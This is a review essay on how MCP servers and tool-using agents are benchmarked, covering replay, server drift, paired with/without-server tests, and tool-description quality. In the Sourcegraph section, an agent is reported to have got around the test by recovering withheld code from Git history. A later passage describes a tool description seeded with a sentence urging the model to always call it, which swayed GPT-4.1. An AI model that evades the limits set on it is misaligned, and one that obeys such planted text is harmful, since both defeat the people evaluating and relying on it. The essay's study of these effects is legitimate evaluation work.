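ThinkingBox can start every run from the same records because Microsoft controls its servers. Many public MCP servers pass on data from outside services that a tester can't reset, such as stock markets and legal databases. A stored answer about Apple's share price goes out of date within a day, and the server that supplied it may later change its tools or shut down. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) deals with changing data by recording tool results and replaying them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately alters the servers and measures how far agents' scores fall.

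### How quickly servers change

The official registry gives a partial picture of how often servers change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of it from April to July 2026 and found that 11.9% of servers' entries changed within 30 days. About three quarters of the servers had no changes over the 89 days, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed, which would add up to 36% in a month if changes fell on servers at random. The actual 11.9% is a third of that because the same servers keep changing.

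A benchmark designer could use this pattern to pick stable servers, but an unchanged entry doesn't guarantee unchanged tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 72,606 version records in the registry and found that none lists the server's tools. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or address. In 370 cases, the same name led to a different host than before.

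Liu and colleagues tracked tools through the version histories of 515 servers. By the latest versions, 32.5% of the original tools had changed and another 22.1% were gone.

Servers also disappear. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found 464 working servers on the public internet on 21 July 2026, and 193 of them (41.6%) did not respond three days later. Liu and colleagues found a much slower decline among remote servers listed on Smithery, a hosting platform, where the share of working servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks. Padilla searched far more widely and probably found more temporary servers. A single failed scan also can't show whether a server has closed or is briefly down.

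Even a server that keeps working may return different data. Kamiński and colleagues repeated recorded calls on live servers, and only 33% of the 938 calls that completed returned the same result. The share was 90% for developer tools but 19% for science and health. A changed result doesn't always change a task's answer, but a benchmark with stored answers would mark some correct answers wrong, more often in some subjects than in others.

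Outright failures were harder to measure. Kamiński and colleagues could trace only 0.4% of the results to a changed tool or missing data, but another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons.

### From a successful run to a DynamicMCPBench task

To create a task, a language model reads the servers' tool descriptions and writes a goal a user might have. A second model, the explorer, pursues the goal on the live servers while the software records its calls and their results. If the explorer succeeds, another model turns the recording into a request and a list of effects that a solution must produce.

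In one task, the user asks for a comparison of the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The request specifies the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and one year of price history. The explorer made 11 calls, from which the model derived six checks:

1. The agent calls `get_tickers_info` for all three companies.
2. It calls `get_earnings` with the period set to quarterly.
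3. It calls either `download` or `get_price_history` for one year of prices.
4. It calls `get_financials` for a yearly balance sheet.
5. It calls `get_financials` for a yearly income statement.
6. Its final message contains "Apple", "Microsoft", "Google", "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet".

The third check illustrates the main idea of accepting any tool that achieves the same effect. However, only 15.5% of tool-call checks in the whole collection list more than one acceptable tool.

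The other checks show how a model can turn one explorer's choices into requirements. The user did not explicitly ask for a balance sheet or an income statement, so an agent that supplied exactly the three listed items would fail. The earnings check is too lenient. It doesn't specify a company, so a single call for Apple would apparently satisfy it. The last check depends on the wording of the final message, although Kamiński and colleagues say their method never grades the final answer.

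They also audited 100 tasks by hand. Nearly all the required calls appeared in the recorded run, and the reviewers judged all of those calls necessary to the goal. But they were checking their own benchmark and knew what they were looking at, so an independent audit might be less favourable.

A task can also list forbidden effects, and an agent that causes one fails the attempt outright. For example, a task that only requires reading a record might forbid deleting it, even though the agent has a tool that can. Agents had a forbidden tool available in 8,496 runs and used it in 75 of them, or 0.9%.

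Finally, a task can set a partial order, which fixes the sequence of only those steps that depend on each other. An agent may have to find a customer's number before looking up the customer's orders, but it could check the weather before or after either step. The Apple task has no forbidden effects or required order, and explicit ordering rules are rare in the benchmark.

### What replay makes comparable, and what it rejects

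When the agent calls a tool during a test, the software looks for a sufficiently similar call in the recording and returns the recorded result. The agent never reaches the live servers, so two models get the same share prices even if their tests are months apart.

If the recording has no similar call, the agent gets an error. The agent can do the recorded steps in a different order or make extra calls, but it can't finish the task by a correct route that the explorer never tried. In the Apple task, the explorer used `download` to get the price history. An agent that called `get_price_history` would presumably get an error, even though the third check lists that tool as acceptable.

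The software also has a live mode, in which any route can work. Kamiński and colleagues don't use it for their leaderboard because a model's score would depend on the day of the test. Recording several solutions to each task would make replay less restrictive, but no set of recordings can cover every valid route.

### Scores for 24 models

The main test used 750 tasks, 50 in each of 15 categories, from a collection built on 121 servers. At pass^3, the 24 models scored from 7% to 51%, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. Average scores fell from 39% on tasks needing a chain of one or two tools to 23% for three or four tools and 13% for five or more. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, but they also tend to have more checks, which gives the grader more chances to reject a correct run.

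Qwen3.7-Max had the top score, 51%. That score is a poor guide to what the best agents can do, because the only models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI were the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

Each agent received the tools it needed plus eight distractors. In a separate experiment on 150 tasks, Kamiński and colleagues had four models rely on a search program that picked eight tools from a catalogue of 1,168. Single-attempt success fell by 16 to 23 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 16.7 points to 9.3, because even the best model can't use a tool the search misses. When the search missed a necessary tool, agents succeeded in only one of 1,905 attempts across all the search settings tested.

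They also gave one model all 1,168 tools at once, so it didn't have to search but had far more tools to choose from. Its score fell by eight points, compared with 20 points when it depended on the search program. A benchmark that includes tool search therefore needs to use the same search program for every model, because otherwise a higher score could be due to a better search program rather than a better model.

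### Human checks on the grader

Human reviewers examined all 750 results for Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest model that Kamiński and colleagues ran on their own hardware. Some results had more than one reviewer, which produced 975 judgements:

| Grader's verdict | Reviewer would pass it | Reviewer would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 488 | 26 |
| Fail | 230 | 231 |

The reviewers agreed with the grader in 74% of cases. They confirmed about 95% of its passes but only half of its failures. If they are right, an agent that the grader passes 53% of the time should pass about 74% of the time. The paper also reports a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.76, but this measures how well the reviewers agreed with one another about the grader.

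Kamiński and colleagues reasonably treat their scores as lower bounds. Their ranking of the models is less certain because a model that often finds unusual solutions could lose more points than one that works like the explorer. They checked only one model's results, so they can't rule this out.

Some tasks also had faulty requirements. When Kamiński and colleagues graded the recorded runs themselves, 104 of the 750 tasks failed their own checks. Removing those tasks raised every model's score by about six points and did not change their ranking. No model solved most of the 104, so part of the 31% reflects faults in the benchmark rather than the limits of the agents.

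### Do models do better on tasks their own family wrote?

Models from several developers wrote the tasks, so the results can be checked for self-preference, where a model does better on tasks from its own family. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 52.2% and 24.0%. But MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each did almost 20 points worse on their own families' tasks, and the average own-family advantage across all models was only half a point.

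These gaps don't prove favouritism, because one model family may write easier tasks than another. If other models also do unusually well on the tasks that GLM models wrote, those tasks are probably easy. If only GLM-5.1 does, favouritism is more likely.

GLM-5.1's overall score and its separate scores on own-family and other tasks imply that its family wrote about 15% of the tasks, which limits how much those tasks can affect its total. When Kamiński and colleagues removed each model's own-family tasks, GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and from second place to third, and the rest of the ranking barely moved. If one family had written every task, this check would have been impossible, and a developer could still have gained an unfair advantage. Spreading the writing across families is therefore a useful precaution.

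### Live data in MCP-Universe and LiveMCPBench

*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the servers live and looks up the correct answer during the test. Of the 84 grading programs for its 231 tasks, 48 fetch current information, such as a flight's price, the weather or the number of issues in a GitHub project. Toolathlon uses the same method for some tasks. The agent can take any route, even one the designers did not expect, because the program checks only the answer.

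This keeps the answers current, but the tasks can still change. Two models tested a month apart may have to search through different amounts of data, and a flight's price can change between the agent's search and the grader's. Someone also has to write a program for each kind of answer and repair it when the source changes.

Luo and colleagues accept this extra work because they consider model judges unsuitable for live data. A judge's knowledge stops at its training date, and its scores may favor a certain style of writing. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids the first problem by giving the judge the record of the run and a list of key points that a solution must cover. The judge can then check whether the agent looked up today's weather and used the result, without knowing the weather.

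The judge still makes many mistakes. DeepSeek-V3, the default judge, agreed with human reviewers on about 79% of runs according to the paper's results section, or 81% according to its introduction. Some other models agreed with the reviewers only 60% to 70% of the time. The audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, which used a different judge, also found frequent disagreement.

LiveMCPBench's 527 tools come in a ready-made package that needs no extra passwords. The package protects testers from changes to the server code, but the news, prices and weather that the tools retrieve can still change. Agents also have to search for their tools, and Mo and colleagues attribute nearly half of all failures to this search. Given the DynamicMCPBench experiment, some of those failures may be due to the search program rather than the model.

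### How MCPEvol-Bench alters its servers

Replay keeps a test stable by preserving a server's past behavior, so it can't show what happens when the developer releases an update. Liu and colleagues tested this with 201 tasks on 123 servers. Old versions of real servers often no longer run, so the team had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the current code as a developer might. In each round, the model chose one of 11 kinds of change derived from real version histories. These include adding, merging or deleting a tool, changing its parameters and rewriting its description. DeepSeek-Chat then tested whether the altered tools worked.

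Each agent attempted the tasks on the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five. DeepSeek-Chat, which had also written the tasks, judged how well the agent fulfilled each one on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
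| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The first three models were almost level on the original servers, but Claude Opus 4.6 was more than half a point ahead after five rounds. A test on one version would not have shown this difference. Llama's scores hardly changed, probably because it was already failing many of the tasks.

One task shows how a small change to a server can make an agent fail. The user wanted high-speed train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai. On the original server, the agent gave the city names to `get-tickets`, received all the trains between the two cities and earned a perfect score. The update added price filters and a note that another tool, `get-station-code-of-citys`, could supply station codes. `get-tickets` still accepted city names, but the agent looked up the codes, searched only for trains between two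 stations and scored 5.

The experiment is close to a paired comparison of server versions, with the model and tasks held constant. Liu and colleagues interpret the falling scores as a failure to adapt, but the scores are more direct evidence that the altered servers were harder to use for these tasks. Each run starts with an empty history, so the agent has no knowledge of the old version to unlearn, except for anything it may have picked up in training.

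Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81, and deleting a tool lowered them by 0.13. Removing parameters had almost no effect. Many servers went through several changes, so these figures can't fully separate the effects of each kind of change. They still suggest that developers should test an update even if all the old calls continue to work.

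Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on 50 older versions of real servers. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 on the older versions and 7.56 on the current ones, so it did better after the real updates, although Liu and colleagues present the result as confirmation that such updates cause the same problem. Most likely, the tasks suited the current versions, and some older ones lacked a tool or option that the tasks needed. Anyone who updates a benchmark's servers therefore has to recheck its tasks, or agents may lose points because the tasks no longer fit the tools.

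## mcpbr: testing the server instead of the model

A company about to install an MCP server and the developer who wrote it both need to know whether an agent will work better with the server than without it. mcpbr, an open-source program from the company Supermodel Tools, tests this by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without a server. In a test on 500 coding tasks, the agent solved fewer with the server connected.

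### What a ranking of models leaves out

As Supermodel Tools points out, MCP-Bench, MCP-Atlas and MCP-Universe don't test whether adding a server improves a model's results. A model that completes 60% of the tasks with a server might have completed 50% or 70% without it.

Some servers obviously help. An agent can't read a private Notion database without a connection to Notion, so removing the Notion server would make those tasks impossible. A buyer would learn more by comparing the server with another way of reaching Notion. It is less obvious whether a server helps when it offers a new way to do something the agent can already do, such as searching code. The agent might benefit from the new tool, or it might give up a method that worked better.

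### The mcpbr experiment

Supermodel Tools tested an experimental server that offers two tools for static code analysis, which examines a program's structure without running it. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. mcpbr ran each task twice in a Docker container, once with the server and once without. Each run could last at most 300 seconds and 30 rounds.

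| | Solved without the server | Not solved without the server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved with the server** | 194 | 18 | 212 |
| **Not solved with the server** | 55 | 233 | 288 |
| **Total** | 249 | 251 | 500 |

The success rate fell from 49.8% to 42.4%. The total cost fell in proportion, by about 15%, from $242 to $205, so each solved task still cost 97 cents.

Someone looking only at usage figures would have missed this, because the agent used the server's tools on all 500 tasks and none of those calls failed. Supermodel Tools thinks the agent relied on the analysis instead of searching for itself, and missed solutions when the analysis was incomplete. Tool calls fell from about 45 per task to 26, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

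### The arithmetic of a paired comparison

The 427 tasks with the same outcome in both conditions don't show which condition is better. That leaves 73 tasks. If the server made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, and the split would be close to even. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even. With b tasks solved only without the server and c solved only with it,

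χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (55 − 18)² / (55 + 18) ≈ 18.8

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 in about 5% of experiments, and a value of 18.8 or more in fewer than one in 10,000.

The size of the loss is (55 − 18)/500, or 7.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(73 − 2.7) / 500 ≈ 1.7 points

where n is the number of tasks. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 4 to 11 points. If Supermodel Tools had used a different set of 500 tasks for each condition, the same scores would have given an interval of roughly 1 to 14 points. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because both conditions face the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

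The documentation for mcpbr includes a much smaller demonstration. The agent solved 8 of 25 tasks with a server for reading and writing files and 5 of 25 without it, which mcpbr reports as a 60% improvement. Even if the server gained three tasks and lost none, three differences would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance. In the one task for which the documentation lists tool calls, the agent with the server made 72 calls, all to Claude Code's built-in tools, and never used the server.

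The documentation also describes the baseline in two ways, as a model that answers without any tools and as the same agent without the server. The sample log supports the second description, because the baseline agent made 57 tool calls. The difference matters because beating a model without tools would be weak evidence of what a particular server contributes.

mcpbr can also compare two versions of a server and reject the new one if too many tasks that used to pass now fail. An agent's results vary from run to run, so some tasks will fail even if nothing has changed. In the documentation's example, two tasks got worse and five got better. A developer who counts only the losses could reject a version that is better overall.

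### How far the result applies

The experiment is good evidence that this server hurt this agent under these conditions, but weaker evidence about why, or about which tasks the server affected. Supermodel Tools credits the server with helping on 18 tasks, but it ran each task only once per condition. The agent might have solved some of those 18 on a second attempt without the server.

The 300-second time limit may account for part of the loss. Runs averaged 258 seconds with the server and 231 without it, so many must have come close to the limit. Starting the server and waiting for its responses used up some of that time. The limits probably held the agent back in both conditions, since the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 49% on these tasks in October 2024.

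Supermodel Tools also concludes that the effect depends on the codebase. The number of solved tasks fell from 77 to 65 on Django and from 14 to 9 on the testing tool pytest, but rose from 3 to 4 on pylint. One more solved task out of ten is too few to show that the server helps with pylint.

The known faults in SWE-bench Verified affect both conditions, so they distort a paired comparison less than they distort a ranking. Memorised fixes could still matter, because a tool that helps find the right file is less useful when the model has already memorised which file to change.

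Supermodel Tools sells code-analysis tools, which makes an unfavourable result more believable. But it also promotes mcpbr, and a surprising result is good publicity for a testing program. The company says it used the records of the runs to redesign the server's tools, but it gives no scores for the new versions. The experiment covers one server, one older model and one kind of task, so its result can't be generalized to all MCP servers.

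### Sourcegraph's comparisons

Sourcegraph, which sells code search, has tested its own MCP server on larger codebases. *CodeScaleBench* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 370 tasks, many of which involve several repositories. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. In one condition, it had all the source code on its machine and used ordinary search commands. In the other, it had no local source code and had to find it with 13 Sourcegraph tools. The test therefore compares two ways of finding code. It doesn't measure the effect of adding Sourcegraph to an agent that already has the code.

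In another version of its post, Sourcegraph reports an overall gain of 0.035, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls it small but statistically significant. The average cost per task fell from $0.73 to $0.51. In one task on the very large Kubernetes codebase, the agent with local files ran out of time after nearly two hours, while the agent with Sourcegraph finished in 89 seconds and scored 0.90.

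Making the comparison fair took much of the work. The agent never used the Sourcegraph tools when the instructions were mild. Forceful instructions in capital letters raised usage to more than 90% of tasks, but the agent sometimes kept repeating failed searches until it had no room left to work. Jarmak needed five versions of the instructions to get acceptable results. Tuning the instructions for one condition can favour that condition unless the final comparison uses new tasks.

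The agent also got around the experiment by recovering the missing source code from the repository's Git history. This would not have been apparent from the scores alone, but Jarmak discovered it by having the transcripts checked, then closed the loophole.

Sourcegraph later reported on 288 tasks in which the agent had access to the same code with and without Sourcegraph's tools. The agent found 27% of the relevant files with the tools and 12% without them, but completed the tasks about equally well. Sourcegraph attributes the similar task performance to the choice of tasks. A later review found that simple text search was enough for about 74% of them, and that 38% of the requests named a file, folder or piece of code to look for. This explanation is plausible, but Sourcegraph arrived at it after seeing the results and would need new, harder tasks to confirm it.

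Sourcegraph's tools cut costs by 15% to 51% on tasks where the agent searched widely without them, but added an average of $0.15 on tasks where it needed seven searches or fewer. Across 113 tasks, the amount of searching without Sourcegraph and the saving had a correlation of magnitude 0.57. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because a run without Sourcegraph in which the agent happens to search a lot also costs more, which makes the saving look larger. Using separate runs to classify the tasks and to measure the saving would avoid this.

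Sourcegraph recommends at least 80 paired tasks for a stable estimate and 200 for a decision about deployment. For a pass-or-fail test, 80 may be too few. If a server caused the same loss as in the mcpbr experiment and changed the outcome of the same share of tasks, a test with 80 tasks would detect the loss only about 40% of the time, compared with about 80% for a test with 200.

### When tools help and when they get in the way

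Two other studies from 2025 point in opposite directions. *Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gave six models access to 30 sets of MCP tools and found that accuracy fell by an average of 9.5%. Input text grew by a factor of 3.25 to 236.5. But the tasks were mostly exam questions and short programming puzzles that a model can answer without tools, and the models were told to use the tools anyway. The study is better evidence of harm from unnecessary tool calls than of harm from MCP servers.

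Song and colleagues also analysed only the cases in which a model called a tool. If their scores without tools cover all the questions, the comparison is between different sets of questions, and models may call tools more often on the harder ones.

*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) added MCP tools to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models. The benefit of a server probably depends heavily on what the agent could already do. A tool that changes a setting directly can save a desktop agent a long series of clicks, whereas Claude Code already has good ways to search a repository.

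### MCP against the command line

Some services offer both an MCP server and a command-line program. GitHub, for example, has an official MCP server with 44 tools and a command-line program called `gh`. A developer choosing between the two needs to compare them with each other, because an agent with neither couldn't do the work.

In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) tested whether the form of the interface matters by giving six models the same actions in three simulated environments, once as MCP-style tools and once as typed commands. In ALFWorld, a household simulation, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with tools and 56.7% with commands. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 64.4% with tools and 59.5% with commands. Commands did better in 10 of the 18 model-environment pairs and tools in 8, so neither form is better in general. Shi and colleagues built the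 commands from the environments' own actions, so the models gained little from having seen real programs such as `git` in training.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the real GitHub service. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. A program then checked the repository and the reported count. Five of the seven harnesses could use either MCP or the command line, and 3 of 19 runs failed with each interface.

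Cost was measured in input tokens, the word fragments a model reads. In 13 pairs with the same model and harness, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Repeating an identical setup typically changed the count by a factor of 1.5, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

The harness had a larger effect. In runs that used only the command line, the median was 14,660 tokens with a minimal harness called pi and 410,797 with Claude Code. The Claude Code figure comes from only two successful runs, and the mix of models differed, but chance is unlikely to explain a 28-fold gap.

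MCP's token use also depends partly on the harness. Four of the five harnesses sent all 44 tool descriptions to the model with every request and used a median of 216,986 tokens in the MCP runs. The fifth, Hermes, fetched descriptions only when the model requested them and used 70,836. Hermes differs from the others in other ways, so how it fetches descriptions may not explain the whole gap.

The study also shows how easily a comparison like this can go wrong:

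- **Agents ignored the server.** In a preliminary experiment, only 6 of 21 runs with the MCP server attached used its tools exclusively. Telling the agent to use MCP made little difference. Removing the login details for the command line was more effective.
- **A setup error looked like a weak server.** A mistake in a configuration file made GitHub refuse every call from the MCP server in one setup. The agent finished with part of the work done, as it might after an ordinary failure. Before Alier Forment and colleagues corrected the mistake, more than 40% of the spending on MCP appeared to have gone to failed runs. Afterwards the figure was 12.9%.

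Task scores also leave out some reasons to choose MCP. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), a conceptual comparison, favours the command line for setup, speed and cost but MCP for security and governance. An MCP server can grant an agent access tool by tool, while an unrestricted command line grants it all at once. A company might reasonably accept a slightly lower success rate for that control.

### Being chosen is not the same as helping

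A server can help only if the agent chooses its tools. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers for 18 kinds of fault in their tool descriptions. It found 3,449 cases in which a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and 3,093 in which it didn't explain what the tool returns.

They then tested how such faults affect the agent's choice. For each of ten servers, a language model wrote descriptions that were good or poor in one respect, while the server's code stayed the same. GPT-4o mini chose tools for 1,000 requests, which ranged from "Read file" to detailed instructions with a full file path. The tools had random identifiers, so GPT-4o mini could not use their names to choose between them.

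| Quality of the description | Selected when poor | Selected when good | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what the tool does and when to use it | 6.2% | 17.8% | +11.6 |
| Matches the tool's behaviour and parameters | 7.1% | 15.9% | +8.8 |
| Covers parameters, results and side effects | 8.4% | 14.3% | +5.9 |
| Leaves out needless detail | 9.1% | 10.6% | +1.5 |

The model could not see the code, so it could not directly check whether a description was accurate. It probably preferred descriptions that sounded more specific, which could include invented ones.

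In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that do the same job and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. But the model may already have chosen some of these servers more than 20% of the time, so the rewritten server's selection rate before the change would have been a better baseline.

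A server can also win this contest without being any better. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools, but added a sentence to one description saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%. The added sentence did not improve the overall results, as the share of cases with at least one correct call was 78.9%, compared with 81.0% when both descriptions were the same.

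The order of the tools also matters. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore tested each pair in both orders. Anyone who compares servers by how often a model picks them would need to do the same.

### Grading servers without any tasks

Running an agent on hundreds of tasks is slow and expensive, so some developers grade servers by inspecting them. Arcade, a company that provides tools for AI agents, has graded 41,902 servers on the quality of their tool definitions, compliance with the protocol, security, and signs that someone maintains them. Its index is called ToolBench but is unrelated to the 2023 benchmark of the same name. For servers that run on the user's machine, tool definitions count for half the grade. Only 0.5% of the servers graded earned an A or better, and 167,333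 of the 218,422 tools received an F.

Those failing grades are hard to interpret. Arcade lists missing descriptions as the most common fault, with 6,568 occurrences. If each occurrence is one tool, that fault explains at most 4% of the Fs. Arcade may be counting servers instead, or most tools may fail for a combination of smaller reasons.

A free program called mcpgrade applies 24 rules to a server's tool definitions. *I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers* (Li, 2026) gave 15 servers an A and 11 a D or F. An old, unmaintained Slack server scored 97 out of 100, while Notion's official server scored 62. Firecrawl, a server that retrieves web pages, scored lowest at 57. Missing parameter descriptions caused 132 of its 134 errors, and its developers could fix these quickly.

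Li also checked the grades against a model's behaviour on simple one-step requests. The model always picked the right tool on well-documented servers, but only 84% of the time on Firecrawl. When no tool suited the request, it declined every time on small, well-documented servers and half the time on Firecrawl. Firecrawl has 26 tools, so its size may be part of the problem.

Neither Arcade nor Li compares the grades with how often agents complete whole tasks. An inspection can find Firecrawl's missing descriptions in seconds, but it probably would not have predicted the loss in the mcpbr experiment, where the agent used the server on every task and every call succeeded.

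## What a shared MCP benchmark would have to contain

SWE-bench took each task from a merged fix and its grader from the tests that came with that fix. MCP has no comparable archive of tasks and tests. When an agent rearranges someone's calendar through an MCP server, the request and the result stay in private accounts, and nobody writes a test to check the result. A shared MCP benchmark would therefore need its designers to find realistic tasks and build the graders themselves.

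### Where the tasks could come from

Many MCP servers are open-source projects with public issue trackers, but those issues report faults in the servers' code. Tasks made from them would test programming, which SWE-bench already does. The issues could still show benchmark designers which kinds of requests tend to fail.

DynamicMCPBench draws its tasks from recorded runs, which come closer to what SWE-bench had. But language models invent the goals, and the checks favour the route one model happened to take.

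Usage logs contain what people really asked for. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, built a benchmark from the logs of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at one organisation whose employees used it for ordinary work. For each task they rebuilt the starting files, rewrote the request so that it made sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. Very few sessions made it through:

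| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 110,170 |
| Agent used tools | 76,155 |
| After removing noise and repeats | 40,713 |
| Passed quality screening | 6,995 |
| A program could check the result | 5,260 |
| Candidate tasks | 414 |
| Final tasks | 281 |

The final tasks closely match the logs in task type, number of user turns, available tools and number of tool calls, but none of these measures shows whether a request depended on a private service. Lv and colleagues replaced private services with stand-ins where they could and rejected tasks where they could not. They acknowledge that tasks that depend on such services are more likely to drop out. People connect MCP servers largely to reach these services, so this method loses many of the tasks that an MCP benchmark most needs.

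### ShellBench

ShellBench takes only the topics of its tasks from real requests, and its developers invent the files and accounts. The OpenClaw Foundation and several partners released it in November 2026, and a December revision covers 19 models in five harnesses.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench* from 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. They grouped similar requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 from each of the 250 largest groups. It judged 233 groups coherent and wrote a short scenario for each. Developers then built each workspace and task around one of these scenarios. Two people checked each workspace, and two senior reviewers both had to accept the finished task.

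The result is 100 tasks. A model judge grades 90 of them, and the median workspace for those 90 has 188 files, such as emails, receipts and chat logs. Some of these files are out of date or are phishing messages. The original requests remain private, so outsiders can't check how well the tasks represent them.

In one task, the agent must find a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one bistro as open, but an email confirms that someone has rented it for that evening. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In 518 attempts, they failed solely because they did not name the files that supported the choice.

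The request called for those files, so the failures are fair. But agents chose the restaurant correctly 98% of the time, and someone who saw only the 26% pass rate might conclude that they can't. The same kind of requirement appears in 77 of the 100 tasks, so separate scores for doing the work and for naming the evidence would make ShellBench easier to interpret.

The choice of model generally mattered much more than the choice of harness, but not among the best models:

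| Median gap in pass rate | 18 models | Five best models |
|---|---|---|
| Best to worst model in the same harness | 47.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Best to worst harness for the same model | 8.3 points | 9.6 points |

Comparing only the five best models necessarily narrowed the gap between models, but that is still the relevant comparison for a buyer considering only the best ones. The same model can also score differently in different harnesses. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code.

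Across all the systems, 42.9% of attempts passed, but all three attempts passed in only 26.5% of the groups of three. Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of this inconsistency may come from the judge, which graded each attempt once.

That judge is GPT-6.1 Sol, which also wrote the scenarios, helped reviewers assess how hard the tasks were, and came third in the ranking. People checked a sample of its decisions on individual criteria without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with 186 of 198 passes and 64 of 80 failures. An attempt must meet every criterion to pass, and the typical task has seven or eight, so one wrong decision can change the result in either direction. Koc and colleagues did not collect human verdicts on whole attempts, so the judge's error rate on whole attempts is unknown.

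ShellBench's agents work through a terminal, tool calls and simulated applications, so it isn't an MCP benchmark, but its method would suit one. Designers could collect anonymised requests from people who use MCP servers, write tasks of the same kinds, and load invented records into real server software, as Toolathlon already does with email.

### Separate tracks for models and servers

A shared benchmark should have one track that compares models on the same servers and another that compares servers while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. In the mcpbr experiment, connecting the server lowered the agent's success rate. No ranking of models would have revealed this, so the server track is necessary.

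The right comparison depends on what the server does. Testers can compare using a code-search server with using no server, but they should compare a Gmail server with other Gmail servers or another way of reaching Gmail.

### A stated sampling frame

A shared benchmark would need a sampling frame, the list from which its designer draws servers or tasks. Without one, readers can't tell what a score represents. Hand-picked servers start successfully more often and have better safety labels than randomly drawn ones, so a benchmark built on them may be easier than real use.

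Afsar published the random seed for his draw and a digital fingerprint of the list he drew from, so anyone with the same list can repeat the draw and detect any change to the list. The list also needs a date, because the official registry grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers in the 39 days before he drew his sample.

His sample left out servers that run only remotely. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) avoided this gap by dividing the registry's source-code repositories into six groups. It drew 12 each from npm, PyPI and remote-only listings, and six from each of the three smaller groups. A benchmark could do the same but give popular servers a better chance of selection, since a random entry may have no users.

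Tasks need weights too. Lv and colleagues define a score that counts each category of task according to its share of real use:

weighted score = Σ (share of real requests in the category × pass rate in the category)

Suppose 80% of real requests only read data and 20% change it. If a benchmark weights tasks by these shares, an agent that passes 90% of the reading tasks and 40% of the tasks that change data scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. With equal weights, it scores 65%. The first score is a better estimate of how often the agent would succeed in ordinary use, but it gives little weight to rare changes that can do serious harm. The benchmark should therefore also report a score for each category.

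### Fixed versions and a way to reset them

More than half of the tools in the MCPEvol-Bench study had changed or disappeared by the latest version of their server. Scores are comparable only if every system uses the same server versions. Liu and colleagues collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers, so old code is often available, but many old versions no longer run. The benchmark should therefore store complete working containers, not just version numbers.

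The benchmark would also have to keep the protocol version and its optional extensions fixed. Granados (2026) explains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that under the July 2026 specification, a client declares in each request which extensions it supports. A weather tool, for example, can then offer an interactive map to clients that can display one. Two harnesses that declare different extensions might therefore get different results from the same server.

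Many servers also keep information between calls. Guo and colleagues left these servers out of their benchmark because their data was too hard to set up and restore. This made the test more repeatable but excluded many tasks involving shopping baskets, bookings and support tickets. If the protocol's maintainers defined a standard set of reset tools like ThinkingBox's, a developer could add them to a server once and every benchmark could use them.

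### Graders that pass their own tests

End-state grading should be the default for tasks that change something. Tasks that produce an answer need claim-by-claim grading, with people regularly checking the judge.

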